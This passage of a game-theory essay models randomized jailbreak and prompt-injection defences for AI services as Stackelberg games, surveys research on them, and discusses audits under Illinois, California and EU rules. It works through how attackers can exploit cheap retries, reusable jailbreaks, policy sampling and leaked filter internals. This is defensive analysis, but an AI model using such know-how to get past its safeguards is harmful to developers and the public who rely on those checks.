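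The number of drunk drivers caught per night fell over time at the fixed checkpoints but stayed steady at the rotating ones, which suggests why the fixed checkpoints failed. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the data and estimated that drivers quickly learned where the police were, and some then took other roads.

The trial supports the case against using predictable places, but it did not test the value of publishing probabilities. Drivers in both groups had to learn the policy from experience, and no station announced its schedule or how often it would use each road. The rotating stations also covered more roads than the fixed ones and were harder to predict. A third group with a published timetable for all three roads would have helped to separate these two effects.

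Banerjee and colleagues used their model to simulate the best campaign if drivers already had correct beliefs about its intensity and length. It would last 20 days, with 90 per cent of checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. Given what drivers actually believed at the start, the best campaign was 100 days long, because the police needed time to convince them that they could meet a checkpoint on any road.

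## A randomized jailbreak defence as a game

A company that runs an AI model has a problem much like that of a police force with too few patrols. Its thorough checks stop most jailbreaks, but they take time and computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. It could apply a thorough check to a random share of requests and a light one to the rest. The company is then the defender, the person attempting a jailbreak is the attacker, and the randomization policy is the probability of using each check on a request. Whether the defender gains by committing to this policy depends largely on how much the attacker has to give up to make an attempt.

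### What a developer can randomize

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks, sorts defences into five types according to where the developer deploys them. Pre-filters, for example, screen the user's text before it reaches the model, while system prompt defences add safety instructions to the text that accompanies every request. Some defences need most of their computation during training, and others add computation to each request. A developer can switch the
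second kind on or off for each request, but to randomize a trained-in defence she would have to keep several versions of the model running.

Stricter checking takes computing time and can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes defences that make a model refuse more requests of every kind from those that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The first kind protects the developer but makes the model less useful to ordinary users. The paper also studies combinations of defences, which are the obvious alternative to choosing defences at random. If the developer could run every check on every request without these drawbacks, she would have no reason to randomize. Because the drawbacks exist, *SoK* (2025), a survey of filters that work outside the model, compares the filters on security, efficiency and usefulness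 together.

Researchers have randomized several parts of these systems, often under the name of moving-target defence. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes this as changing a system's configuration so that attackers have to start learning again. Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Jailbreaker in Jail*. According to a third-party summary, their system filters candidate answers from several models and randomly picks one of those that remain, which cut the success rate of attacks from 37.5 per cent to zero. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) instead varied the decoding settings in *FlexLLM*, which control how a model chooses each next word.

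Two later papers deal with prompt injection, in which text inside a document or a user's input overrides the instructions of the system that processes it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) randomizes how the system combines its own instructions with outside text, and reports that this stopped more than 98 per cent of attacks. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) generates a new pair of markers around the outside text for every request, instead of drawing from a fixed pool as the original method did. An attacker who has to guess the markers is playing matching pennies with coins that have a great many sides. Drawing the markers takes the developer almost no effort, and knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker.

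*Safety Game* (2025) randomizes the answer itself. The system chooses probabilities for several candidate replies without knowing whether the reply will be scored on helpfulness or safety, which is decided by chance. This mixed strategy addresses uncertainty about the user's intent rather than an attacker who has studied the policy. None of these designs divides requests between a check that uses few resources and one that uses many, which would be the closest equivalent to posting a guard.

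### How well the security game fits

The targets in a jailbreak game could be the techniques an attacker might use to disguise a request. Coverage is then the probability that the developer's defences stop a given technique. Some assumptions of the security game carry over better than others:

| Assumption in the security game | Counterpart in a jailbreak defence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker | A stricter check lowers the attacker's chance of success | Good for most checks |
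| The defender has a fixed number of guards | The developer has limited capacity for strict checks | Partial, since she could buy more |
| Only coverage of the attacked target affects the payoffs | Only the handling of the harmful request matters | Poor, since strict checks also affect harmless requests |
| The attacker strikes one target, once | He makes one attempt with one technique | Poor if he can retry or reuse a technique |
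| A guard can leave out any target on a schedule | A filter can ignore any technique it would normally catch | Possible, but an odd thing to build |

The Stackelberg model also assumes that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not the result of the draw. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a filter that works only on the text of the prompt, distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, attackers who know that one is active, and attackers who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the filter only against the first kind of attacker, and the paper claims no robustness against the third. An attacker who knows a fixed rule knows what will happen to his request, unlike the attacker in the Stackelberg model.

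The targets could also be the attacker's goals. If he wants one particular piece of forbidden help, any technique that works gives him the same gain and does the developer the same harm, so she cannot steer him towards a less damaging success. But an attacker who only wants to embarrass her may be content with any forbidden answer, while she cares far more about some answers than others. Commitment could then help her, as it did in the three-target example, by diverting him to a less damaging goal.

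### Game models of jailbreaking

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a security game. The attacker has a goal and disguises it with a technique from a list. The defender divides a limited budget of effort among all pairs of goals and techniques, and her effort on a pair determines how likely she is to stop an attack that uses it. The attacker picks the technique with the lowest coverage for his goal.

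Suppose there are N techniques, the budget is c, the most common goal has probability p, and effort against one technique gives no protection against the others. In equilibrium, the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − (c/N) × p.

The defender spends her whole budget on the most common goal and spreads it evenly over the techniques, and the attacker chooses among them at random. With a single goal, ten techniques and a budget of 2, she stops each technique 20 per cent of the time. If the attacker combines two techniques in every attempt, he has 45 pairs to choose from, and she stops each pair about 4 per cent of the time.

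In an experiment on GPT-3.5 behind a filter, Wu and colleagues found the same tendency. The share of attempts that passed the filter and produced some useful help rose from 20 per cent with two available techniques to 45 per cent with ten, and to 50 per cent when each attempt combined two techniques. The model dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer systems.

This game is zero-sum because the attacker maximizes the same number that the defender minimizes, so the defender gains nothing by committing. This remains true in a more realistic version in which effort against one technique also gives some protection against others. In that version, the defender can't always lower one coverage probability without lowering others, so the SSAS property may fail, but the minimax theorem doesn't depend on that property.

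Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a whole conversation. In each round, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the reply before he writes the next one. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets +1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get zero. Han and Zhu call the defender the Stackelberg leader, but she commits to one visible reply per round, not to a set of probabilities. This game is also zero-sum, so mixed commitment adds nothing. The payoffs make the defender's problem too easy in one respect, because she could reject every request without penalty.

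Other researchers use games to train models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a zero-sum game between an attacking model and a defending one, and proves that every response is safe in Nash equilibrium if a plain refusal scores zero. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantee holds only on average. They require the defending model's reply to be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In that equilibrium, the probability that the defending model gives an unsafe reply is zero.

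This result depends on the defender seeing the prompt and having a reward that correctly identifies the safe replies. A developer who could judge every prompt that well would not need to randomize. The security game is relevant when she has to decide how carefully to check a request before she knows whether it is harmful.

Wen and colleagues penalize the defending model for refusing harmless requests, and give the attacking model the negative of the defending model's whole reward, plus a bonus for correctly formatted output. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against opposite rewards because the attacking model can then earn reward by provoking gibberish, which is a failure by the defending model but gives nobody harmful help. They instead reward the attacking model for getting a useful answer to a harmful request or a refusal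 of a harmless one. Their objection is about what makes good training. The change makes their game non-zero-sum, but neither it nor the formatting bonus represents what a real attacker spends on an attempt.

### Why defence costs alone give commitment no value

It might seem that wrongly refused requests would be enough to make commitment useful, since they hurt the developer without helping the attacker. They are not. Let G(d, a) be the attacker's gain when the developer uses defence d and he takes action a. Suppose that her loss from the attack equals his gain, and that defence d also costs her k(d), whatever he does. The payoffs are

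developer: −G(d, a) − k(d)

attacker: G(d, a).

Now add k(d) to the attacker's payoff. He has no control over d, so this changes none of his best responses, whether or not he knows her policy. Her payoffs are the same as before, and the two players' payoffs now sum to zero. By the minimax theorem, her payoff is therefore the same in the Nash and Stackelberg models. *If the developer's loss from an attack equals the attacker's gain, commitment has no value, however much her defences cost her.*

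The same argument works if the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. It also means that Wen and colleagues could count wrong refusals as gains for the attacker without changing the solution, as long as he could not influence how many there were.

The attacker's costs are different. Korzhyk and colleagues cite Vicki Bier's observation that an attacker's payoff may depend on the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender. Let m(a) be this cost, with m(a) = 0 if he stays away. His payoff is now G(d, a) − m(a), and hers is unchanged.

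In the Nash model, the developer takes the attacker's action as given, so adding m(a) to her payoff does not change her best responses. After both additions, the game is zero-sum, with value v to her. Her actual payoff in Nash equilibrium is v minus the attacker's average spending on attacks, because she doesn't really receive m(a).

In the Stackelberg model, the defender can influence the attacker's action, so his costs affect which policy she prefers. She can't get more than v, and she gets exactly v if she commits to her equilibrium policy and staying away is one of his best responses to it. *In that case, the value of commitment equals the attacker's expected spending on attacks in Nash equilibrium.* That spending hurts him without benefiting her, and he can avoid it by staying away when she commits.

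### An illustrative example of deterrence

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer can give a request a light check or a strict one. The strict check costs her 1 in delays and wrongly refused requests, so using it with probability x costs x on average. A jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 under the light check and 0.1 under the strict one. Success is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the developer 10, and each attempt costs him 3. The expected payoffs, the developer's first, are:

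| | Attacker makes an attempt | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Light check | −5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Strict check | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |

The game has the same structure as the inspection game, so its only equilibrium is mixed.

An attempt earns the attacker 10 × (0.5 − 0.4x) − 3 = 2 − 4x, so he is indifferent at x = 0.5. If he makes an attempt with probability q, the strict check saves the developer 4q and costs her 1, so she is indifferent at q = 0.25. An attempt then succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and her Nash payoff is

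−0.5 − 0.25 × 0.3 × 10 = −1.25.

If the developer commits to x = 0.5, the attacker is still indifferent and, by the usual convention, stays away. Her only loss comes from the checks, so her payoff is −0.5. With x = 0.51, he strictly prefers to stay away, and she gets −0.51. Her policy is essentially the same in both models, but commitment is worth 0.75 to her, which equals what he spends on average in Nash equilibrium (0.25 × 3).

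If attempts are free, the attacker always makes one, since even the strict check lets 10 per cent through. The developer then always uses the strict check and gets −2 in both models. Between these cases, the result depends on the cost of an attempt:

| Cost of an attempt | Probability of the strict check | How often he attacks in Nash equilibrium | Nash payoff | Commitment payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
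| 0 | 1 | always | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 25% | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | never | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost of an attempt from 2 to 4, for instance by making accounts harder to open, does not help a developer who cannot commit, because she responds by checking less and the attacker tries just as often. A developer who can commit keeps the whole benefit.

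Commitment also matters less when strict checks cost less. If a strict check costs k instead of 1, for any k below 4, all the developer's payoffs in the row for a cost of 3 are multiplied by k. Halving the cost of the check therefore halves the value of commitment. Faster filters lower this cost. For example, *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small safety classifier that outperforms the previous best by nearly 10 per cent on English benchmarks and runs 4.5 times as fast.

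As in the three-target example, too much protection hurts the developer much less than too little. Suppose she believes an attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 3, but it lowers it by only 2. If she commits to x = 0.5 based on that belief, the attacker attacks every time and she gets −3.5. If she uses x = 0.8 to be safe, he stays away whether the figure is 2 or 3, and she gets −0.8.

### Repeated attempts

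An airport attacker may get only one chance, but someone whose jailbreak fails can usually try again. At x = 0.5, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

If every attempt costs the attacker 3, retrying alone does not defeat deterrence, because each attempt has an expected profit of zero and ten are no more attractive than one. Retrying is a problem for the developer when further attempts cost little. Suppose the attacker pays 3 once to open an account and can then make ten attempts for free. His expected profit at x = 0.5 is about 9.7 − 3 = 6.7. Even if the developer always used the strict check, he would succeed about 65 per cent of the time and make an expected profit of about 3.5, so no mixture of the two checks could deter him.

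An attacker can learn from failure, so real attempts are not independent. Han and Zhu tested automated attackers against DeepSeek-V3. The stronger of their two search methods averaged 17 successful jailbreaks in 50 rounds and 79 in 200. A defence that blocked prompts too similar to earlier successes, real or simulated, reduced these numbers to 5 and about 39. The success rate per round against this defence therefore rose from 10 per cent over 50 rounds to about 20 per cent over 200. Han and Zhu ran each test only five times, but the results suggest that a formula that assumes independent attempts can understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

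A defender can limit retries by making the attacker stop too early. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes answering suspected attacks with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak. Suppose that half of all failures in the example look like successes and that the attacker stops at the first apparent success. His chance of ever getting real help then falls from 97 per cent in ten attempts to about 46 per cent.

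Wu and colleagues analyse a similar defence, which leads the attacker to mistake a well-defended technique for the weakest one. The defender can then concentrate her effort where she knows he will attack. With ten techniques, a budget of 1 and two goals with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, his success rate falls from 94 to 40 per cent. They prove that this defence never does worse than the original equilibrium, assuming the attacker believes the false signals. An attacker who knew about the deception could test the answers he received or switch to another technique, so the result does not describe an equilibrium with a fully informed attacker.

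### When to make the draw

The developer also has to decide how long each draw lasts. She could draw a check for each request, each account, or each release of the model. At x = 0.5, a single attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time in all three cases, but the results of repeated attempts depend on how long the draw lasts.

If she draws once per account, half of all accounts always get the light check and half always get the strict one. The probability that at least one of ten attempts on an account succeeds is then about 99.9 per cent in the first group and 65 per cent in the second, for an average of 83 per cent. With a fresh draw for each attempt, the probability is 97 per cent, because an attacker who gets the strict check on one attempt may get the light one on the next.

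However, he can learn which kind of account he has. After three failures, the probability that it has the strict check rises from 50 to about 85 per cent. If new accounts are cheap, he can abandon it and open another. With one attempt on each of ten accounts, his chance of success is back to 97 per cent. He also learns from a success, after which his next attempt on the same account succeeds with probability 0.43 instead of 0.3. If he wants more than one harmful answer and each attempt costs 3, the first attempt breaks even and a success makes the next one profitable. The developer would therefore have to use the strict check more than half the time to deter him.

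If the developer draws a check once per release, every attacker faces the same one, so they can pool what they learn. If they discover which check is in use, she loses the benefit of randomizing. Under the light check, the attacker expects a profit of 2 from an attempt, so he makes one and she gets −5. Under the strict check, he stays away and she gets −1. Her average is −3, which is worse than the −1.25 she gets in Nash equilibrium with a hidden draw. If she expects the draw to leak, she does better to always use the strict check and get −1.

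Redrawing the checks more often shortens the time for which an attacker can use knowledge of the current draw, which is the main argument for a moving-target defence. But a technique that beats every check in the pool will still work after every redraw.

### Reusable jailbreaks

In the example, half of all attempts get past the light check, but whether the same prompts succeed each time is unspecified. If the outcome depends only on the prompt, an attacker who finds one that beats the light check can keep resubmitting it. With x = 0.5 and a fresh draw for each request, he has about a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting the light check at least once in ten submissions. The developer can prevent this by always giving identical prompts the same check, but a reworded prompt would get a new draw.

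A technique that works for many requests also spreads the cost of finding it. Suppose the attacker pays 3 to develop a technique and can use it on n requests before the developer blocks it. His cost per attempt is 3/n, and the strict-check probability needed to deter him is

x = (5 − 3/n)/4.

This is 0.5 for one use, 0.875 for two and 1 for three. With four or more uses, he has a net gain even if the developer always applies the strict check. In both models she then gets −2 per request, as if attempts were free, and commitment has no value. If he shares the technique with other people, the number of uses may be far larger.

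In the model of Wu and colleagues, an attacker who uses one technique for every goal can never do better than one who picks the weakest point for each goal. In their basic equilibrium the two do the same, because the defender covers all techniques equally. She could stop the first attacker if she knew which technique he would reuse, but he can choose it at random before he starts. He is then effectively attacking several targets at once, a case where Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ.

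How much the developer gains by committing therefore depends on how quickly she finds and blocks new jailbreaks. In the example, she gains 0.75 per request if she blocks a technique after one use, 0.375 if she blocks it after two, and nothing if it survives four uses.

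## Publishing, fixing or hiding a jailbreak defender's policy

In the example with the light and strict checks, the developer gets −0.5 if her policy deters attackers and −1.25 in Nash equilibrium. She gains the difference only if attackers know how often she uses the strict check and expect her to keep to that rate. She could publish the rate. Attackers may also work it out themselves, since anyone can send requests to a public AI service and study the replies.

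### What attackers can learn by sampling

If every reply shows which check the developer used, an attacker can estimate the probability x of the strict check by counting. To come within d of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, he needs about

n = 1.96² × x(1 − x) / d²

independent draws. The number is highest at x = 0.5, where he needs 384 draws, or roughly 400, to come within 5 percentage points.

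The replies may reveal the draw less clearly. Suppose the strict check wrongly refuses 5 per cent of some kind of harmless request and the light check refuses 1 per cent. The refusal rate is then 0.01 + 0.04x. To estimate x to within 5 percentage points, the attacker must now measure the refusal rate to within 0.2 points, which takes about 28,000 requests. He must also already know each check's refusal rate.

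The attacker could instead count how often his own jailbreak attempts succeed. Their success rate is 0.5 − 0.4x, and he needs about 2,000 attempts to estimate x to within 5 percentage points. At 3 each, the attempts cost him 6,000, which he recovers only if he has a use for about 600 successes. Attackers who share their results can divide this cost. They don't have to work out x, because an attacker's profit depends only on his chance of success.

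In the example, attackers stay away if x is above 0.5, so they need to know x only well enough to tell that it is. The developer can make this easier by adding a margin:

| Probability of the strict check | Developer's payoff if attackers stay away | Draws needed to estimate the probability to within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.51 | about 9,600 |
| 0.55 | −0.55 | about 400 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | about 100 |
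| 0.70 | −0.70 | about 25 |

All four payoffs are well above −1.25. A developer who relies on sampling to make her policy known should therefore choose a probability clearly above the minimum.

### Changing the policy

If the developer changes the probabilities at will before attackers can learn them, attackers can infer little about her current policy from what they observe, and the game returns to the Nash model. The less attackers see, the longer she must keep a policy for them to learn it. If together they observe 100 draws a day, they need about four days to recognize a policy of 0.55 and more than three months to recognize one of 0.51.

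Changing the policy by a fixed random rule has a different effect, because the rule is also a policy that attackers can learn. Suppose the developer tosses a coin every morning to choose between strict-check probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. For an attacker who makes one attempt without sampling first, this is the same as a constant 0.5. But about 25 draws are usually enough to tell which probability is in use. An attacker who samples in the morning will attack on the 0.3 days, when the developer's payoff is −4.1, and stay away on the 0.7 days, when it is −0.7. Her average payoff is −2.4, which is worse than in Nash equilibrium.

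She can avoid this and still benefit from changing her defenses. Her commitment concerns the attacker's chance of success, so she can replace filters or reword instructions as often as she likes, as long as the new versions stop attacks about as often as the old ones.

### Probabilities, draws and internals

A developer who publishes "the policy" might disclose the probability of each check, the check currently in use, or how the checks work internally. The theory of commitment supports publishing the probabilities at most. Revealing which check was drawn would leave the developer worse off than in Nash equilibrium. This happens, for example, when the developer draws a check once per release and the result leaks.

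The internals raise a different issue. In the Stackelberg model, the attacker learns how likely each defence is, but this knowledge doesn't make any defence weaker. A jailbreak filter may well become weaker once attackers know the rule it applies. The following table shows what happens in the example if disclosure raises the success rate of attempts under the strict check, while the light check, which has no secrets, still lets half of them through:

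| Success rate under the strict check | Strict-check probability needed for deterrence | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (nothing disclosed) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 30% | 1 | −1 |
| 35% | impossible | −4.5 |

Small leaks do little harm because the developer can compensate by using the strict check more often. When leaks exceed 30 per cent, an attempt is profitable for the attacker even if the developer always uses the strict check, and her payoff drops by more than three units.

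One argument for disclosing the internals anyway dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Making a system's design public also lets outsiders find its faults. If they helped the developer improve her light check so that it let through 40 per cent of attempts instead of 50, she would need the strict check only a third of the time and would get −0.33. At 30 per cent, she would not need the strict check at all.

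Kerckhoffs's principle suits some jailbreak defences much better than others. If a system puts new random markers around outside text for every request, the markers work somewhat like a key, because an attacker who knows the design still has to guess them. A filter with a fixed rule, such as AlcaTRAz, has no key. Whether it would still deter attackers after its rule was published depends on how much they would gain from knowing the rule, which the experiments on AlcaTRAz don't measure.

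### What publishing the probabilities adds to sampling

Sampling informs only the attackers who do it, and someone who tries a jailbreak once or twice learns almost nothing about the developer's probabilities. Let p be the share of attackers who know the policy, and suppose the rest make an attempt a quarter of the time, as in Nash equilibrium. The developer's payoff is then −1.25 + 0.75p. If sampling informs 40 per cent of attackers and publication would inform 80 per cent, publishing raises it from −0.95 to −0.65.

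The gain is larger if uninformed attackers assume that nobody is checking. They then make an attempt at every opportunity, and the developer gets −3.5 each time. If she can tell them her policy and they believe her, she gets −0.5.

Attackers may also overestimate the defence. Suppose the developer uses the strict check only 20 per cent of the time, but attackers believe the figure is 80 per cent and stay away. As long as the mistake lasts, she gets −0.2, which is 0.3 more than the best published policy can give her. If she published the true figure, they would attack and she would get −4.4, so she would have to raise the probability to 50 per cent before publishing. But a few dozen informative draws would expose the mistake, so the advantage is precarious on a service that anyone can sample. The police in the disguised-resource game were in a stronger position because the attacker could not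 count the hidden units.

Publication also lets outsiders examine the policy. A security researcher who knows how cheaply people can open new accounts might notice, before attackers do, that the developer has overestimated the cost of an attempt and set the probability too low.

For this purpose, the probability of the strict check is not very informative by itself, because outsiders can't tell whether 50 per cent is enough without knowing how often each check stops an attack. A developer could instead publish the share of test attacks that her system stops, which is closer to what deters an attacker. But that share goes out of date as attackers find new techniques, while the probability of the strict check stays the same unless she changes it.

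If the defender published separate figures for each topic, attackers would learn where they are most likely to succeed. In a security game, she may want this, since she can steer them to a target she cares little about. But if she has underrated how dangerous the answers on a topic are, publishing the figures directs attackers to it.

### The temptation to relax the checks

Once attackers stay away, the strict checks stop no attacks but still lower the developer's payoff by 0.5 per request on average. She could quietly stop using them, so Conitzer's objection to unsupported statements applies to her announcement.

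The prospect of future business can make her keep her word. Suppose the service will handle H requests, and attackers would need T of them to notice that she had dropped the strict check. She saves 0.5 on each of the first T requests. After that, nobody trusts her and she gets the Nash payoff, which is 0.75 lower than before. Cheating pays only if

0.5T > 0.75(H − T),

that is, if T is more than 60 per cent of H. A company that plans to run a service for years has no reason to cheat if attackers would notice within weeks. This calculation leaves out the damage done by attackers who notice before she does that the game has changed, which makes cheating less attractive still. On the other hand, it assumes that the people who make the decision care about the whole period. A manager under pressure to cut this quarter's computing bill may not.

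Attackers may also take a long time to notice a change in the policy. If the policy deters all of them, nobody makes the attempts that would reveal the change. The same problem arises when observing the leader lowers the follower's payoff and the follower thinks he already knows the leader's action. Someone therefore needs a different reason to keep probing. A bug bounty, in which a developer pays outsiders who report successful jailbreaks, or a contract with independent testers could provide one. Their attempts do no harm if they report what they find, and a rise in their success rate would show that the defence had weakened. Attackers can rely on this warning only if the testers are free to publish it.

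The developer can promise a minimum probability instead of an exact one. In the example, she is only tempted to check too little, so promising to use the strict check on at least 55 per cent of requests works as well as promising exactly 55 per cent. She will choose the minimum while attackers stay away, and can use the strict check more often in an emergency without breaking her promise. A minimum is also easier for others to verify.

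### Audits and logs

An auditor with access to the developer's records can see which check she used for each request. A random sample of 10,000 entries gives the probability to within 1 percentage point. If the records are complete, the auditor can count all of them.

The developer could still cheat in two ways that such a count would not detect. She could falsify the records, or she could pick the light check whenever a strict one would be inconvenient and claim that the choice was random. To rule out the second, she could deposit a sealed list of random numbers with the auditor in advance and use it to make the draws. The research team in Rajasthan took a similar precaution with the rotating checkpoints. The list would have to stay secret while in use, because it determines every draw.

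She could also keep the probability the same and make the strict check less strict. The records would still show the promised share of strict checks, even if the check now stopped far fewer attacks. An auditor would have to count how often the developer used the check and also test it, for example by running the same confidential set of attacks against it every year and comparing the results. Auditors of a randomization policy therefore need access to the system's internals, even if the public sees only a probability.

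An annual audit may find a violation many months after it began. This is soon enough to influence a developer who faces a serious penalty, but it does not help an attacker decide today whether to believe her. He has to judge whether the eventual penalty exceeds what she can save in the meantime.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Of the three US states with laws on the most advanced AI models, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which became law in July 2026, applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic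 risks, comply with it, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

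The audit would most clearly cover a randomization policy if the developer wrote it into her framework. The framework must describe how she approaches "applying mitigations" to catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't require her to state how often she applies any of them. The auditor would have no probability to check if she promised only "appropriate safeguards". If she promised to run a strict check on at least 55 per cent of requests about biological weapons, the auditor could compare that promise with the records, and she could face a civil penalty for breaking it.

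Even then, the commitment would be limited, because the developer can revise her framework at any time. She has 30 days to publish and explain a material change, so attackers could be relying on an outdated figure for up to a month. The Act also covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These risks include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but not most of the answers that people try to extract by jailbreaking a model.

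The penalties may be too small to offset the savings from dropping the strict check. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer becomes subject to the audit, and $3 million for each later one. In an invented example, a service handles a billion requests a day, uses the strict check on half of them, and saves a hundredth of a cent for each check it skips. Dropping the strict check would save $50,000 a day, so the developer would recover the maximum first penalty in 20 days. Losing reputation after a published finding could easily matter more than the fine.

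Other provisions give the developer reasons to keep her word between audits. She may not make materially false or misleading statements about how she manages catastrophic risk, unless she makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This could cover a policy she announces outside the framework. The Act also protects employees responsible for safety who report violations to the state. If the company cut its strict checks, a few engineers would have to know, and any of them might tell the attorney general long before the next audit.

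Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors judging compliance would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection is much stronger against a framework of general promises than against a stated probability, which two competent auditors with the same records would calculate in the same way.

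### What developers may withhold

In September 2025, California imposed the same duty to publish and follow a framework, but did not require an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

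Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report can be part of a system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Large developers must summarize in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. These requirements do not mention the probability of using a particular safeguard.

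California and Illinois let a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, her cybersecurity, public safety or national security. She must describe what kind of information she has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The internals of a filter would often qualify. The case for redacting a probability is weaker, because publishing a policy that deters even attackers who know it does not endanger the public. Redaction protects the public most clearly when the probability is too low to deter attackers and they don't know it, which is also when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

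In Illinois, the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the omitted details. The General Assembly gave the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the audit report on request, but the developer is allowed to make the same kinds of redactions in their copy.

European regulators can ask for more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after releasing the model, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They also agree to keep track of the main decisions behind those mitigations. A regulator could use these provisions to ask how often a developer applies a strict check and why it chose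 that rate.

The public gets much less information under the Code. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, with "high-level descriptions" of the mitigations. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the mitigations less effective. A developer could therefore publish a minimum probability and disclose the filters' internals only to the AI Office, which is close to what the theory recommends, but she could also publish neither.

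The Code also requires signatories to report on serious incidents. Each report must eventually include an analysis of the cause, including the inputs used and any circumvention of the signatory's safeguards. Regulators would therefore learn about a jailbreak that had led to serious harm, but not about a developer who had relaxed her checks without serious harm following.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act without following the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or access to a model.

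### Proposals for wider audits

Several proposals would extend independent audits beyond Illinois. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, the government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). A new Virginia law directs officials to study a similar arrangement. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that includes external audits, but it is voluntary and nonbinding, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

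As introduced in July 2026, a different federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. An outline released on 19 November would instead let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the revised text had not appeared by the end of that month.

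Legislators also have to decide who should choose the auditor. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The Illinois rules on payment and financial interests address part of this problem, but the developer still picks the firm and decides whether to rehire it. An attacker would have more reason to trust a published probability if someone else made those decisions.
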